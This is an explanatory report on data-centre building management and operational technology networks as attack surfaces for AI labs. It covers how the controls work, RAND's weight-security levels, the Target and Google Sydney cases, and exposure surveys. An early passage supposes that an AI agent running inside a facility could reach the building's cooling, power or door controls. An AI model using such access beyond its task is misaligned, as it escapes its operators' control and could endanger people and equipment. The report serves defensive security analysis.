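# Building management and operational technology networks as attack surfaces at AI labs

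## What facility networks are and what an AI lab keeps beside them

A modern building has computers that run the fans, open and close valves, switch from mains power to batteries, unlock doors and store camera footage. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) that handles email, documents and code. The *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines OT as programmable systems that "interact with the physical environment" or manage devices that do. Factories and pipelines depend on OT, as does any large office. Facility networks are the OT networks that serve a building's climate control, power, fire protection, cameras, doors and, in some places, robots.

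AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have offices with badge readers and ceiling cameras. Their models run in data centres, where the servers would overheat without constant cooling. The building's controls are therefore close to things that thieves, rivals and foreign intelligence services want. How much this closeness matters depends on wiring, contracts and working habits. It matters when an outsider breaks in through the building's systems. It may also matter when an AI agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, runs inside the facility and can reach the controls from there.

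### What the equipment does

Apart from the servers, most of the machinery in a data centre is for cooling and power. Chillers make cold water, pumps move it, and air handling units blow air across the cold coils; some halls bring liquid directly to the chips. Electricity comes in through switchgear (heavy switches and breakers). It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries carry the load while the generators start, and reaches the racks through power distribution units. The National Academies' *Challenges in Federal Facility Control System Cyber Security* (2023), a white paper that gives its author's views and not the academies', names all of these except the chillers and pumps as components that a cyber incident can affect if nobody secures them. The paper also counts accidents as incidents, such as an update that disables a system.

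A building management system (BMS), also called a building automation system, connects much of this equipment. It consists of central software and the controllers under it. In a data centre, the BMS usually controls heating, ventilation, air conditioning and humidity, and a disruption to any one of them could cause an outage, according to *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), guidance from NPSA, Britain's protective security authority. Some operators also link the BMS to the fire alarm and suppression systems to limit the spread of smoke and fumes, according to *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings*, NPSA's guidance for data-centre customers.

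Doors have their own physical access control system, which consists of badges, readers, door controllers and a server. When someone holds up a badge, the reader passes its data to a door controller, the server checks whether that person may enter, and the controller unlocks the door or keeps it locked. The server, which may be in the building or in a vendor's cloud, stores the list of users, their access rights and a log of every attempt to open a door, including who made it.

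Robots are the newest addition. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported that some sites have adopted robot guard dogs. To the network, a robot dog is a camera and a computer with a radio link, and it can walk to places that have no fixed camera.

### From a sensor to a screen and back to a valve

European standards divide a BMS into three levels, which *A Critical Review of Cyber-Physical Security for Building Automation Systems* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes roughly as follows.

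| Level | What sits there | Common languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management | Server, operators' workstations, routers | BACnet over ordinary internet protocols |
| Automation | Controllers for chillers, air handlers and boilers | BACnet, LonWorks, KNX |
| Field | Sensors, actuators, small controllers on single machines | Modbus, KNX, manufacturers' own protocols |

BACnet is an open protocol that building equipment uses to communicate. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, developed it. Modbus is a protocol common across industrial control.

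For example, a sensor behind a row of servers might read 27°C in a hall that the operators want at 24°C. The sensor, on the field level, sends its reading to a controller on the automation level, over plain wires or as a Modbus message. The controller compares the reading with the target it holds, called the set point, calculates a correction from a fixed formula, and sends a command to an actuator, here a small motor on a chilled-water valve. The valve opens further, more cold water flows through the coil, and the air cools. The next reading is lower, so the next correction is smaller. No person takes part in such loops, and NIST gives their cycle time as anything from milliseconds to minutes.

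Meanwhile, the controller sends the reading, often over BACnet, to the management-level server, which stores it and shows it on an operator's screen. If the operator raises the set point from 24°C to 25°C to save electricity, the server sends the new value to the controller, which closes the valve a little at its next cycle.

The operator sees only what the controller reports about the room, not the room itself. NIST lists inaccurate information on operators' screens among the incidents that an OT owner may face, because an intruder could use it to hide a change or to provoke the staff into making a harmful one. The output of one control loop can also serve as the set point of another, so a single wrong number can have effects well beyond the valve that its own loop controls. In some systems a person still has to respond to the readings. For example, when a sensor raises an alarm about a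 hot server room, someone in the control centre starts the spare air conditioner.

### Why the defences are weak

Li and colleagues explain that security was not a main requirement for BACnet's designers because building systems had no outside connections and their cables lacked the easily accessible sockets of an office network. As a result, BACnet and Modbus have neither authentication, which proves who sent a message, nor encryption, which keeps others from reading it. A controller that receives a well-formed command has no built-in way to check where it came from. A secured version of BACnet now exists, but according to the National Academies white paper, it and similar standards leave out sensors and other low-level devices. Those devices are also the hardest to improve because they typically lack the processing power for full security features.

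OT also stays in service for 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, according to NIST, compared with three to five for ordinary IT. Updates are slow because both the vendor and the owner have to test each patch, and the owner must plan the outage days or weeks ahead. Outages are especially hard to schedule for equipment that keeps a hall of servers from overheating. Many systems run on operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches, and some vendors' service agreements forbid the owner to install another company's security software. Owners also have safety reasons to be cautious about changes. A controller that restarts at the wrong moment can do real damage, and NIST holds that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

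Vendors, clients and field engineers often share credentials for the management software, as Li and colleagues report, and some subsystems may have their own direct internet connection so that a vendor can give remote support. In data centres, according to NPSA, outside service providers often manage the infrastructure and use its networks to do so. One contractor can serve many sites. Bloomberg Government describes Salute, which supplies guards, security technology and other services, as working for 80% of data-centre operators worldwide, a figure that presumably comes from the company. Few companies make controllers, according to the white paper, so otherwise unrelated buildings contain similar devices with the same flaws.

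Responsibility tends to be split between departments in ways that leave gaps. NIST notes that control engineers, not IT staff, typically manage control networks. A security department often handles guards and badges, while IT handles laptops. The white paper describes building networks as subnets inside subnets with several organisational silos, which could leave nobody with a complete map. NPSA suggests asking data-centre owners whether they operate the BMS from a secure area rather than from reception, so some presumably do use reception.

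These statements describe design and practice, and they come from official guidance and a review of published research. They don't measure how often anyone breaks in. Even among the attack-detection studies that Li and colleagues collected, 54% used simulated data and 38% used data from real sites.

This matters more because facility networks no longer stand alone. Li and colleagues write that most devices on a building's OT network have some exposure to the internet through the IT network. NIST warned in 2026 that the risk of attack increases significantly as owners connect building controls to corporate networks and the cloud. An intruder who compromises one machine can then attempt lateral movement, which means moving from that machine to others on connected networks.

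The usual remedy is segmentation, in which the owner divides the network so that a break-in in one part does not give access to the others. NIST recommends firewalls between the office network and OT, an intermediate zone so that no traffic passes directly from one to the other, and separate logins for each. A one-way gateway is a stricter barrier, made of hardware that lets data out of a network but physically cannot carry anything back in. Staff elsewhere can still watch the temperatures, but they can't adjust or repair anything through it. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. Engineers traditionally isolated the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and nuclear plants this way, though NIST notes that some newer designs exchange data with the ordinary controls.

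### What an intruder can want from a building

An intruder can use a facility network to reach other networks, commit sabotage or gather intelligence. These uses are worth distinguishing because they require different access and different defences.

An intruder may use a building's systems only as a stepping stone, entering through a poorly guarded controller or a contractor's account and moving on to a network that holds something worth stealing. Li and colleagues include the link from OT to IT among the four targets they identify in a building's systems, since an intruder there could pose as one of the building's own devices. NPSA warns that external connections can be "pathways into the heart of data centre operations". This attack requires a route between the facility network and the valuable one. Good segmentation makes the route hard to find, and a real air gap removes it, at least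 for network connections.

A saboteur doesn't need such a route and only has to reach the cooling, the power or the doors, because a lab that has cut its servers off from every other network still needs cold water. Li and colleagues divide the effects of attacks on building controls into corrupted, delayed and blocked signals. A corrupted reading could make the controller close a valve it should open, while a blocked command leaves the valve where it was as the room warms up. Anthony Ferrante, a consultant and former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that whoever compromises this layer "could essentially shut down all those computers". That is his opinion about what is possible, and how far it holds depends on backup equipment, manual controls and how quickly staff notice.

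Gathering intelligence takes the least access, since the intruder only has to read. Camera footage shows who works where and what is on the desks. Door logs list names and hours. Floor plans and maintenance schedules show an outsider how a site works before anyone visits. Li and colleagues call collecting data without interrupting communication a passive attack. Staff have little to notice, because nothing in the building changes. An outsider can also get some of this information without hacking a system. NPSA advises data centre builders to keep sensitive design information off public planning portals. *The data hall*, guidance from NPSA's predecessor CPNI, tells customers to consider what the location of their racks, their company's name around the site and their staff's uniforms reveal.

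One break-in can serve more than one of these purposes, but proof that an attacker can achieve one is weak evidence that they can achieve another. Someone who can change the temperature of a meeting room may not be able to reach a file server, and someone who has stolen a floor plan may not be able to shut down a chiller.

### What an AI lab has to protect

The most valuable thing an attacker could steal is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused on protecting weights because they combine the computing, data and research that went into training. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the computing alone reportedly cost $78 million. A thief who copied the weights could use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the lab applies to its customers. The thief would still need the model's architecture, the design into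 which the numbers fit, but RAND thought it might be possible to infer that from the weights. The thief would also need computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

The weights have some protection because of their size. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so exfiltrating it, or copying it out of the lab's storage, is easier to spot or block than stealing a document. Research lacks this protection. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many more people have to know it than have to touch the weights. Much the same is true of source code and training methods. Cryptographic keys and passwords are smaller still, and a thief with the right key can read an encrypted copy of the weights.

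A lab also needs uninterrupted computing. Bloomberg Government wrote that even the slightest disruption at an AI data centre can have long-term consequences for training, though it gave no figures. RAND acknowledges that availability and model integrity (whether someone has tampered with a model) matter, but leaves both outside its analysis, so its security levels grade protection against theft. They are relevant to attackers who use a facility network as a stepping stone or a source of intelligence, but much less so to a saboteur who wants to stop the servers.

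RAND defines each of its five security levels by the attackers that a system can likely stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs and experienced hackers who attack at random. SL2 covers professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort. SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority, though RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim such a system would stop most of them. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND drew up the measures from the literature and from interviews with some thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed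 sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

This scheme first covers building equipment at SL3, where RAND expects a lab to monitor and secure its full supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners". RAND also lists evading physical access control systems among its 38 ways to steal weights.

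### Who runs the building

RAND wrote its measures for the labs, but a lab often doesn't control the air conditioning in the data centres it uses. A lab may own its data centre, lease one or rent capacity from a cloud company, and a large lab may combine these.

SpaceX, which develops AI models, owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis where it has trained its own models and agreed to host another lab. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would take more than 300 megawatts of capacity there. SpaceX had by then moved its own training to another site, Colossus 2, according to a statement by its chief executive, Elon Musk, quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). Musk also reserved the right to reclaim the capacity if a customer's AI "engages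 in actions that harm humanity". He said this publicly, and the companies did not disclose the terms of the contract, but the remark shows how a tenant can lose its computing without any break-in.

Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a newer programme, Anthropic Direct, which is meant to reduce the company's dependence on these competitors, as "essentially standing up its own data centers". Other companies will still find the land, supply the power and manage the data centres day to day, and Anthropic will lease computing from them for $125.2 billion over five years.

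A data centre's operator usually controls its perimeter, guards and BMS, according to NPSA. Customers can add cages and locks around their racks, but NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* (2023) points out that people the customer does not know may work close to its equipment in a shared hall. The customer also has little say over how the operator divides the building's networks. NPSA advises customers to find out whether their own systems connect to the operator's BMS, who has access to it, and whether anyone has assessed it for weaknesses and acted on the result. Operators should disclose such security details at the tendering stage, under a non-disclosure agreement, and NPSA considers an in-person visit the best way to check on-site protection.

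## Target, 2013: a refrigeration contractor's stolen login

In November 2013, intruders entered the network of Target, one of the largest US retailers, with a login they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and then stole about 40 million payment card numbers. The contractor said its login was for billing and paperwork, and no official account mentions an intrusion into any store's heating or cooling, although commentators often describe the attack as a break-in through the air conditioning.

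The most detailed official account is *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*, which the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote for the committee's chairman. It came out in March 2014, before Target had finished its own forensic examination, and relies on press reports and outside experts' published analyses.

### From the contractor to the cash registers

The contractor was Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania firm that mostly maintains supermarket refrigeration. At least two months before the card thefts began, someone sent its employees emails carrying malware, which may have recorded their passwords. The Senate staff took this from KrebsOnSecurity (2014), where the reporter Brian Krebs cited unnamed people close to the investigation. Krebs thought the attackers probably hadn't set out to hack Fazio. Such emails often go to huge numbers of people, and the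 senders look for useful victims afterwards. If so, attackers can get into a large company through a supplier they didn't deliberately target.

The intruders entered Target's network on 12 November. The staff took this date from the New York Times, and testimony by Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, supported it. Between 15 and 28 November the intruders put malware on a small number of cash registers, apparently as a test, and by 30 November it was on most of Target's registers. When a customer swiped a card, the register briefly held the card's data unencrypted in memory, where the malware copied it. The basic version of this program sold for about $2,000 on criminal forums. An executive at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated", while a Homeland Security official called it "incredibly sophisticated". The low price suggests that this part of the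 attack didn't need a state's resources.

On 30 November the intruders installed a second program on one of Target's servers to move the stolen data through the network and past the firewall. The transfers began on 2 December, according to the security company Seculert, and over two weeks the attackers collected 11 gigabytes through a server in Russia. Dell SecureWorks analysed a sample of the malware and found that it sent data only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide the transfers in the traffic of busy shopping hours. An attacker stealing a terabyte of model weights would have to hide about 90 times as much data.

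Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December. It confirmed the intrusion three days later and removed the malware from nearly all its registers the same day. About 25 registers were offline at the time, and staff disabled the malware on them on 18 December (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy*). Target told the public on 19 December, a day after Krebs broke the story. In January it added that the intruders had also taken names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses of up to 70 million customers. The often-quoted total of 110 million victims is too high because it counts at least 12 million people twice.

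### The alerts

Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that Target had begun installing a $1.6 million malware detection tool from FireEye six months before the attack, and that a team in Bangalore monitored Target's computers around the clock. When the intruders installed their second program on 30 November, the tool raised an alert and the Bangalore team passed it to the security centre in Minneapolis, which did not react. The reporters had spoken to more than ten former Target employees and to eight people with specific knowledge of the hack.

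More alerts followed when the intruders updated the program on the night of 2 December. Target's antivirus software had also flagged the same server around 28 November. The FireEye tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to.

Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014) quotes the Bloomberg reporters as saying that both sets of FireEye alerts came before any stolen data left Target. The Senate staff's dates clearly support this only for the first set, which came two days before the transfers. The second came late on the day the transfers began.

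Target disputed that nobody had looked at the warnings. Mulligan (2014), in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, told the committee that Target's systems logged more than a billion activities a day, which software narrowed to a few hundred for Target's staff to review. Those few hundred included some of the intruders' activity, which the staff evaluated but, on this account, misjudged. The Senate staff also thought this possible, because the FireEye alert had only the generic name "malware.binary" and could have looked like another false alarm.

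### What the stolen login was for

KrebsOnSecurity (2014) first named Fazio on 5 February 2014. Krebs wrote that it wasn't clear why Target would give a heating and cooling company access to its network. He quoted an unnamed security expert at "a large retailer", who explained that large chains often monitor temperatures and energy use in their shops, and that vendors need remote access to maintain the software. The expert was describing retailers in general, but the remark gave readers a plausible explanation for Fazio's access to Target's network, and it is probably one source of the usual account.

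Fazio corrected the story a day later, stating that it did not remotely monitor or control heating, cooling or refrigeration for Target and that its data connection was "exclusively for electronic billing, contract submission and project management". Dissent's *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services* (2014) reproduces the statement in full. Krebs added it to the original article, but the first version of the story persisted. SecurityWeek's *Target HVAC Contractor Says It Was Breached By Hackers* reported Fazio's denial, then quoted several outside experts on the dangers of networked heating systems, none of whom cited evidence from the investigation. One imagined a repairman plugging an infected laptop into the network that held the climate controls.

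Fazio had an obvious interest in playing down its access, and another part of its statement is doubtful. It claimed its security was "in full compliance with industry practices", but investigators told Krebs that the firm relied mainly on a free malware scanner. The free version ran only when someone started it, and its licence did not permit business use.

Fazio's description of its connection to Target is supported by much better evidence than the story about air conditioning. A former Target employee told Krebs that nearly all contractors used an external billing system called Ariba and a separate website for projects and contracts. Mulligan testified that the login gave access to the "outermost portion" of Target's network, and the Senate staff adopted Fazio's description. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the forensic evidence isn't public.

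A supplier's account and a building's controls are separate things to defend. Fazio's account was on Target's ordinary business systems, and was the kind a company gives to any firm that sends it invoices. Air-gapping every refrigerator in every shop would not have stopped this attack. The attack also doesn't prove that someone who takes over a refrigerator can reach a cash register. The case gives an AI lab reason to worry about every account that it or its landlord has issued to the firms that service the building, including accounts that can't adjust any building equipment.

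### How the intruders crossed the network

The evidence in the Senate report is uneven. The numbers of stolen records and the date of the Justice Department's warning come from Target. The description of how the intruders extracted the data comes largely from companies that had analysed the malware, and their analyses are the closest the report has to forensic evidence. The accounts of the phishing of Fazio and the response to the alerts come from journalists citing unnamed sources. The explanation of how the intruders got from a billing system to the cash registers is mostly guesswork, and the Senate staff wrote that "reports do not make clear" how they did it.

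The staff repeated two theories. One came from the former employee who had described the billing system to Krebs, and who prefaced the theory with "I would have to speculate". The employee reasoned that Target's administrators probably logged in to that system's server with their ordinary company accounts, so the server must have had some connection to the rest of the corporate network. The other theory, from Krebs and Dell SecureWorks, was that the intruders used a default account belonging to a common IT management program. The staff noted that nobody had explained how the intruders got the password.

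The staff also inferred that Target had failed to isolate its most sensitive systems, since the intruders had reached them. According to the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), Mulligan testified that Target did have proper segmentation and that an assessor had certified it under the card industry's security rules two months before the attack. Asked how the intruders had crossed, he answered, "I don't have the answer to that." The certificate is weak evidence of segmentation, because Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, had told Krebs that the rules did not require separate networks for payments.

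An investigation by US states that ended in 2017 found that the attackers used a vendor's stolen credentials to reach a gateway server and then exploited "weaknesses in Target's system", according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach* (2017). They also got into a customer service database, which presumably explains the stolen contact details. This official finding confirms the outline of the story, but the announcement does not identify the weaknesses. A committee that spent 21 months examining shareholders' claims against Target's directors and officers wrote a 91-page report, which was "apparently not public", according to the law firm Freshfields.

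The most specific evidence about Target's internal network is a leaked assessment obtained by KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Days after the breach, Target had hired consultants from Verizon, who carried out the assessment. They found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the cash registers. In one test, they took over a deli counter scale and used it to communicate with registers in a different shop. Within a week, they had cracked 86% of the more than 547,000 passwords they had found. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the assessment was genuine.

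If they are, the Senate staff were probably right about the segmentation and Mulligan was wrong. The deli scale is also closer to the usual story than anything in the breach itself, because a piece of shop equipment did give access to the payment system. But the consultants were the ones who used it, and they were already inside the network. Their tests show that an intruder could easily have crossed into the payment system, but not which route the thieves took.

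### Where Fazio or Target could have stopped it

The "kill chain" in the Senate report's title is a way of analysing intrusions that researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011. It divides an attack into seven steps, all of which the attacker has to complete, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. The Senate staff listed what each company could have done at each step.

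| Step | Fazio | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance: attackers gather information | – | Publish less about its suppliers; share warnings with them |
| Weaponization: they prepare the malware | Run anti-malware software that works in real time | – |
| Delivery: they send it | Train staff to recognize phishing; scan incoming files | Require a second proof of identity from suppliers who log in |
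| Exploitation: the malware runs | – | Follow up the alerts or allow automatic deletion; heed industry warnings about such malware |
| Installation: they gain a lasting foothold | – | Remove default accounts; let only approved programs run |
| Command and control: they direct the malware from outside | – | Watch for logins in unexpected places; filter outside connections |
| Actions on objectives: they take the data | – | Allow transfers only to approved servers; act on the alerts |

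Fazio could have acted at two of the seven steps and Target at six. Mulligan agreed at the hearing that poor vendor security was a factor, but most of the missed chances came after the intruders had finished with Fazio. The staff thought the intruders were probably no longer using Fazio's login when they moved through the network.

The list was made in hindsight, and blocking one step might not have been enough. If Fazio had caught the malware, the same people might have got a password from another supplier. Measures at Target's end would have worked whichever supplier the attackers had compromised. A second proof of identity, such as a code from a device, would have made a stolen password useless by itself. But a former manager of Target's vendors told Krebs that the company gave such devices only to suppliers with direct access to confidential information. Mulligan likewise testified that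 Target did not evaluate the security of vendors it considered low-risk.

This seems reasonable if a supplier's login can't be used to reach important systems. Litan defended Target on these grounds, arguing that a company that believed its networks were properly divided would not have needed the extra check for everyone. Target's low rating for a refrigeration firm therefore depended on a barrier elsewhere in its network, and Verizon's testers later found little sign of one.

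### The costs

Target had recorded $252 million in breach costs by the end of 2014, partly offset by $90 million in insurance payments, according to the company filing summarized in Mintz's *Target Data Breach Price Tag* (2015). A later filing, quoted by Advisen, put the total at $264 million, with the insurance figure unchanged. Both totals are for Target's own expenses; at the March 2014 hearing, Senator Claire McCaskill cited an estimate of about $200 million in costs to the banks and credit unions that had to replace customers' cards.

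In May 2017, Target agreed to pay $18.5 million to 47 states and the District of Columbia. The settlement also required the company to put an executive in charge of security, hire an outside assessor, use two-factor logins for certain accounts, and separate its card systems from the rest of its network.

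## Google's Sydney office, 2013, and later surveys of data-centre controls

In April 2013, two security researchers logged in over the internet to the building management system of Google's Wharf 7 office in Sydney. They reached its heating and cooling controls, which the thieves who robbed Target later that year did not. They changed nothing, told Google, and published the story in May with Google's permission. Li and colleagues list the case first in a timeline of attacks on buildings from 2013 to 2021, although it was a demonstration by researchers. The evidence for it is the researchers' own account and Google's reply.

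### What the researchers saw and left alone

Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle worked for Cylance, a year-old Californian security company that used such demonstrations to showcase its work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyber-security firm Cylance works to read hackers’ minds* (2013). Cylance's *Google's Buildings Hackable* (2013) describes how the company found Google's system while searching the internet for vulnerable control systems, without having targeted Google. The office used Niagara, a platform from the Honeywell company Tridium that brings equipment from different manufacturers together on one screen. Google had not installed a fix for known flaws in the software, and the researchers used those flaws to get the administrator's password.

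Once inside, the researchers could open a menu of building functions and a plan of the third floor showing its water and air-conditioning systems. ASIS International's *Smarter Structures, Safer Spaces* (2018), which draws on an article in Wired, adds a roof plan, the temperature of the water in the pipes and the position of a leak in the kitchen. One button had no obvious purpose, and the researchers wrote that they were "afraid to test it". They didn't take full control of the device running the software, though they believed they could have.

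Because nobody tried the controls, accounts differ on what an attacker could have done with them. The Los Angeles Times wrote that an intruder could have made the office unbearably hot or burst its water pipes, though the burst pipes are best treated as speculation. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers had full control of the building's security systems as well as its climate. According to iTnews' *Researchers find backdoor to Google Australia's office system*, Google told Wired that the system could not control electricity or elevators. Rios's statements are closer to Google's. He told Threatpost that this device mainly ran heating and cooling, although other organisations used the same product for fire alarms, elevators and doors.

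Google also said that the system had no link to its corporate network or to other automation systems. This is the most important claim in the case about the risk of theft, but it is Google's own, and the researchers did not report testing it. If it is true, an intruder could have studied the floor plan and made the staff uncomfortable, but could not have used the system to reach Google's source code over the network.

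Cylance wrote that Google quickly took the system offline. The researchers had reported the problem through Google's reward programme for flaws in its products, and Rios had asked for any money to go to a charity for wounded veterans. Google decided that the finding did not qualify. This suggests that the programme's designers hadn't been thinking about buildings, though it may have been a routine reading of the rules.

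### Why Google had missed it

Google had people who understood such problems, and Rios had once worked on its security team. The flaws were also known, since Rios and McCorkle had already reported them to Tridium. SecurityWeek wrote that a fix took a year to arrive and that customers then failed to install it. By April 2013 the fix had been available for months.

Google did not explain the lapse in its reported comments. HD Moore, then chief research officer at the security company Rapid7, gave a general explanation in Dark Reading's *Google Building Management System Hack Highlights SCADA Security Challenges*. He said the engineer who sets up a building's climate controls "may be a contractor working for the finance department" and may never deal with the IT team. Even a security team that is excellent at patching the machines it knows about can leave such a device unpatched for years, because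 nobody has told the team that the device exists.

Research partly funded by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, found the same split between facilities, security and IT staff in other organisations. Three quarters of the security and facilities professionals said they knew how such systems were built, but most showed a limited understanding of the weaknesses. They rated all the weaknesses as about equally serious, whereas installers and cybersecurity specialists saw large differences and worried most about attacks on the controllers in the middle of the system. The people who understood the systems best often had little influence, because clients tended to hear an installer's security advice as a sales pitch. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, so the findings are more useful for describing the problem than for measuring it.

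By 2013 there was also official evidence that intruders used such openings. ICS-CERT (2012), the US government's response team for industrial control systems, investigated a state government building that had become unusually warm in January 2012. Its analysts found in the access logs that an unauthorized user had changed the temperature settings over the internet, although the system required a password. The staff had already restored the settings and disconnected the system. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS-CERT reports two hacks on building management systems*, the building also used Niagara, and intruders had compromised another system at a New Jersey manufacturing company. ICS-CERT added that owners often did not know their control systems had devices on the internet.

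Cylance said it had found more than 25,000 systems like Google's facing the internet. Tridium advertised over 245,000 installations worldwide, according to Threatpost, so if both numbers are right, about one in ten was reachable. Cylance had broken into one of them and inferred the condition of the rest from the information they exposed. Rios kept looking for exposed systems after he moved to another company, and in 2014 he told ICS-CERT about an arena in Sochi whose heating and cooling system was on the internet (ICS-CERT, 2014).

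### A count from outside the buildings

More recent totals for exposed control systems of every kind are larger, though they depend heavily on which devices are included. The security-ratings company Bitsight counted 180,000 in 2024, up from 160,000, according to TechRadar's *Unforgivable exposure*. In a separate count, which Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026, the internet-monitoring company Censys found that about 38% of such devices were in North America. These totals include water treatment controllers and fuel-tank gauges, and don't show how many devices serve data centres.

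In 2026, for *An Invisible Attack Surface*, researchers at the security company TrendAI took the coordinates of 1,063 US data centres from a map that Business Insider had compiled from permits and utility filings. They then used a public search engine to find internet-connected devices that use industrial or building-control protocols and were listed within a kilometre of one of those sites. They did not contact the devices. The search returned 73,847 records, including many decoys, ordinary web servers and other false matches. After filtering, the researchers kept 6,300 "high-confidence" devices, 81% of which used BACnet or Niagara's own protocol.

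The devices are probably real, though somewhat fewer than 6,300. They were found at 3,991 internet addresses, and TrendAI counted each combination of device and port (a numbered channel for one type of traffic), so a device that responds on two ports could be counted twice. The survey's serious weakness is its use of the word "near".

The search engine infers a device's location from the records of internet providers, which register whole blocks of addresses to a single place, such as a regional office or the middle of a city. Every customer with an address in that block seems to be at that place. In TrendAI's example, a controller in a Manhattan office and another in a Bronx warehouse could both appear at New York's City Hall. The 6,300 devices fall on just 82 points on the map, one of which has 925. The 15 largest clusters are all close to official city centres and contain 92% of the devices.

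Most of the 6,300 devices counted as "within a kilometre of a data centre" are therefore known only to be somewhere in a provider's service area, in a city where a data centre stands close to the registered point. Nobody can tie any of the 6,300 to a particular building on this evidence. TrendAI acknowledges this but argues that the limitation strengthens its finding, because an attacker interested in data centres would probably come across these devices anyway. That doesn't follow, because an attacker who takes over the heating in a warehouse across town is no closer to getting into a data centre.

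The same problem affects the finding that newer data centres are more exposed.

| First permit | Data centres | With at least one device "nearby" | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2010 | 266 | 13 | 4.9% |
| 2010–2015 | 203 | 17 | 8.4% |
| 2016–2020 | 267 | 27 | 10.1% |
| 2021 onwards | 327 | 43 | 13.1% |

Only 100 of the 1,063 sites had any device nearby, even by this generous measure. The gap between 4.9% and 13.1% would be too large to attribute to chance if the sites were independent, but a single point on the map can make every data centre around it count as exposed. Most devices are assigned to city centres, so the rate for each age group may largely reflect how many of its data centres are near a city centre. The year given for each site is that of its first recorded permit, which may not be the year the controls were installed. TrendAI suggests that builders in a hurry leave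 default settings in place and that new equipment comes ready for remote access. Both explanations are plausible, but they can't be tested with these figures.

The table also doesn't quite match the headline number of 6,300 devices. TrendAI gives the average number of devices per exposed site for each period, and multiplying these averages by the number of sites gives a total of about 5,040. Double-counting devices near two data centres wouldn't explain the gap, because it would make this total too high.

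The article does not compare its search around data centres with one around similar places that have none. Building controls are common among exposed equipment everywhere. Censys' *Research Report* found that over 80% of about 1,700 exposed control interfaces in Britain belonged to building systems. A search around city halls or football stadiums might therefore give similar results.

The best evidence that data centres themselves are exposed is a group of 16 devices from Vertiv and its Liebert brand, which make precision cooling and backup power for server halls. TrendAI thinks these strongly suggest that some data centres' own equipment is online. That may be right, but a hospital or an office with a server room can buy similar equipment. Two of the devices were supposedly 0.45 kilometres from a known data centre, but that distance comes from the same provider records, which are not nearly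 precise enough to support it.

The count offers some evidence that owners are slow to act. TrendAI compared the versions that devices reported with public lists of flaws and estimated that 15% of its findings had a flaw rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity, though it did not test any of them. The count included 434 devices still running the generation of Niagara that Google's office used in 2013, for which Tridium no longer issues fixes.

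### A count from inside

In *State of CPS Security*, Claroty, which sells security for industrial and building equipment, analyses 750,805 devices inside what it calls the world's biggest data-centre facilities ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, a broader term than OT). These devices are known to belong to data centres, unlike those in the outside count, but 289,010 of them are ordinary IT devices. The most relevant group is the 174,577 that Claroty classes as data-centre infrastructure, meaning equipment for power, cooling, building management, fire protection and physical security.

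Of these, 993 were directly exposed to the internet. Claroty gives this as 0.4%, but 993 is just under 0.6% of the total. Another 32,157, or 18%, were "one hop" away from an exposed system. For example, a power meter might send its readings to a server that also connects to a cloud service. An outsider can't contact the meter directly, but could try to reach it after taking over the server.

The second number may be less alarming than it sounds. The report says the systems in the middle make "risky outbound connections", but a machine that connects out to the internet does not necessarily accept connections from it. An attacker would first have to compromise that machine, for instance through a stolen login or a poisoned update. The report also puts the 18% "exactly" one hop away, while Claroty's *Data Center Exposures and the Pathways Putting Data Center Assets at Risk*, a blog post about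 the same research, says "no more than" one. The July press release from Claroty (2026) includes directly exposed devices in its figures for power distribution and cooling, and the report leaves them out, but there are so few that the percentages hardly change.

The report's totals are harder to reconcile, because it breaks down the one-hop devices for four types of equipment and later gives new totals for two of them without explanation.

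| Equipment | Devices | Directly exposed | One hop away | Total given later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 (20%) | 30,610 |
| Power distribution units | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 (41%) | – |
| Heating and cooling | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 (33%) | – |
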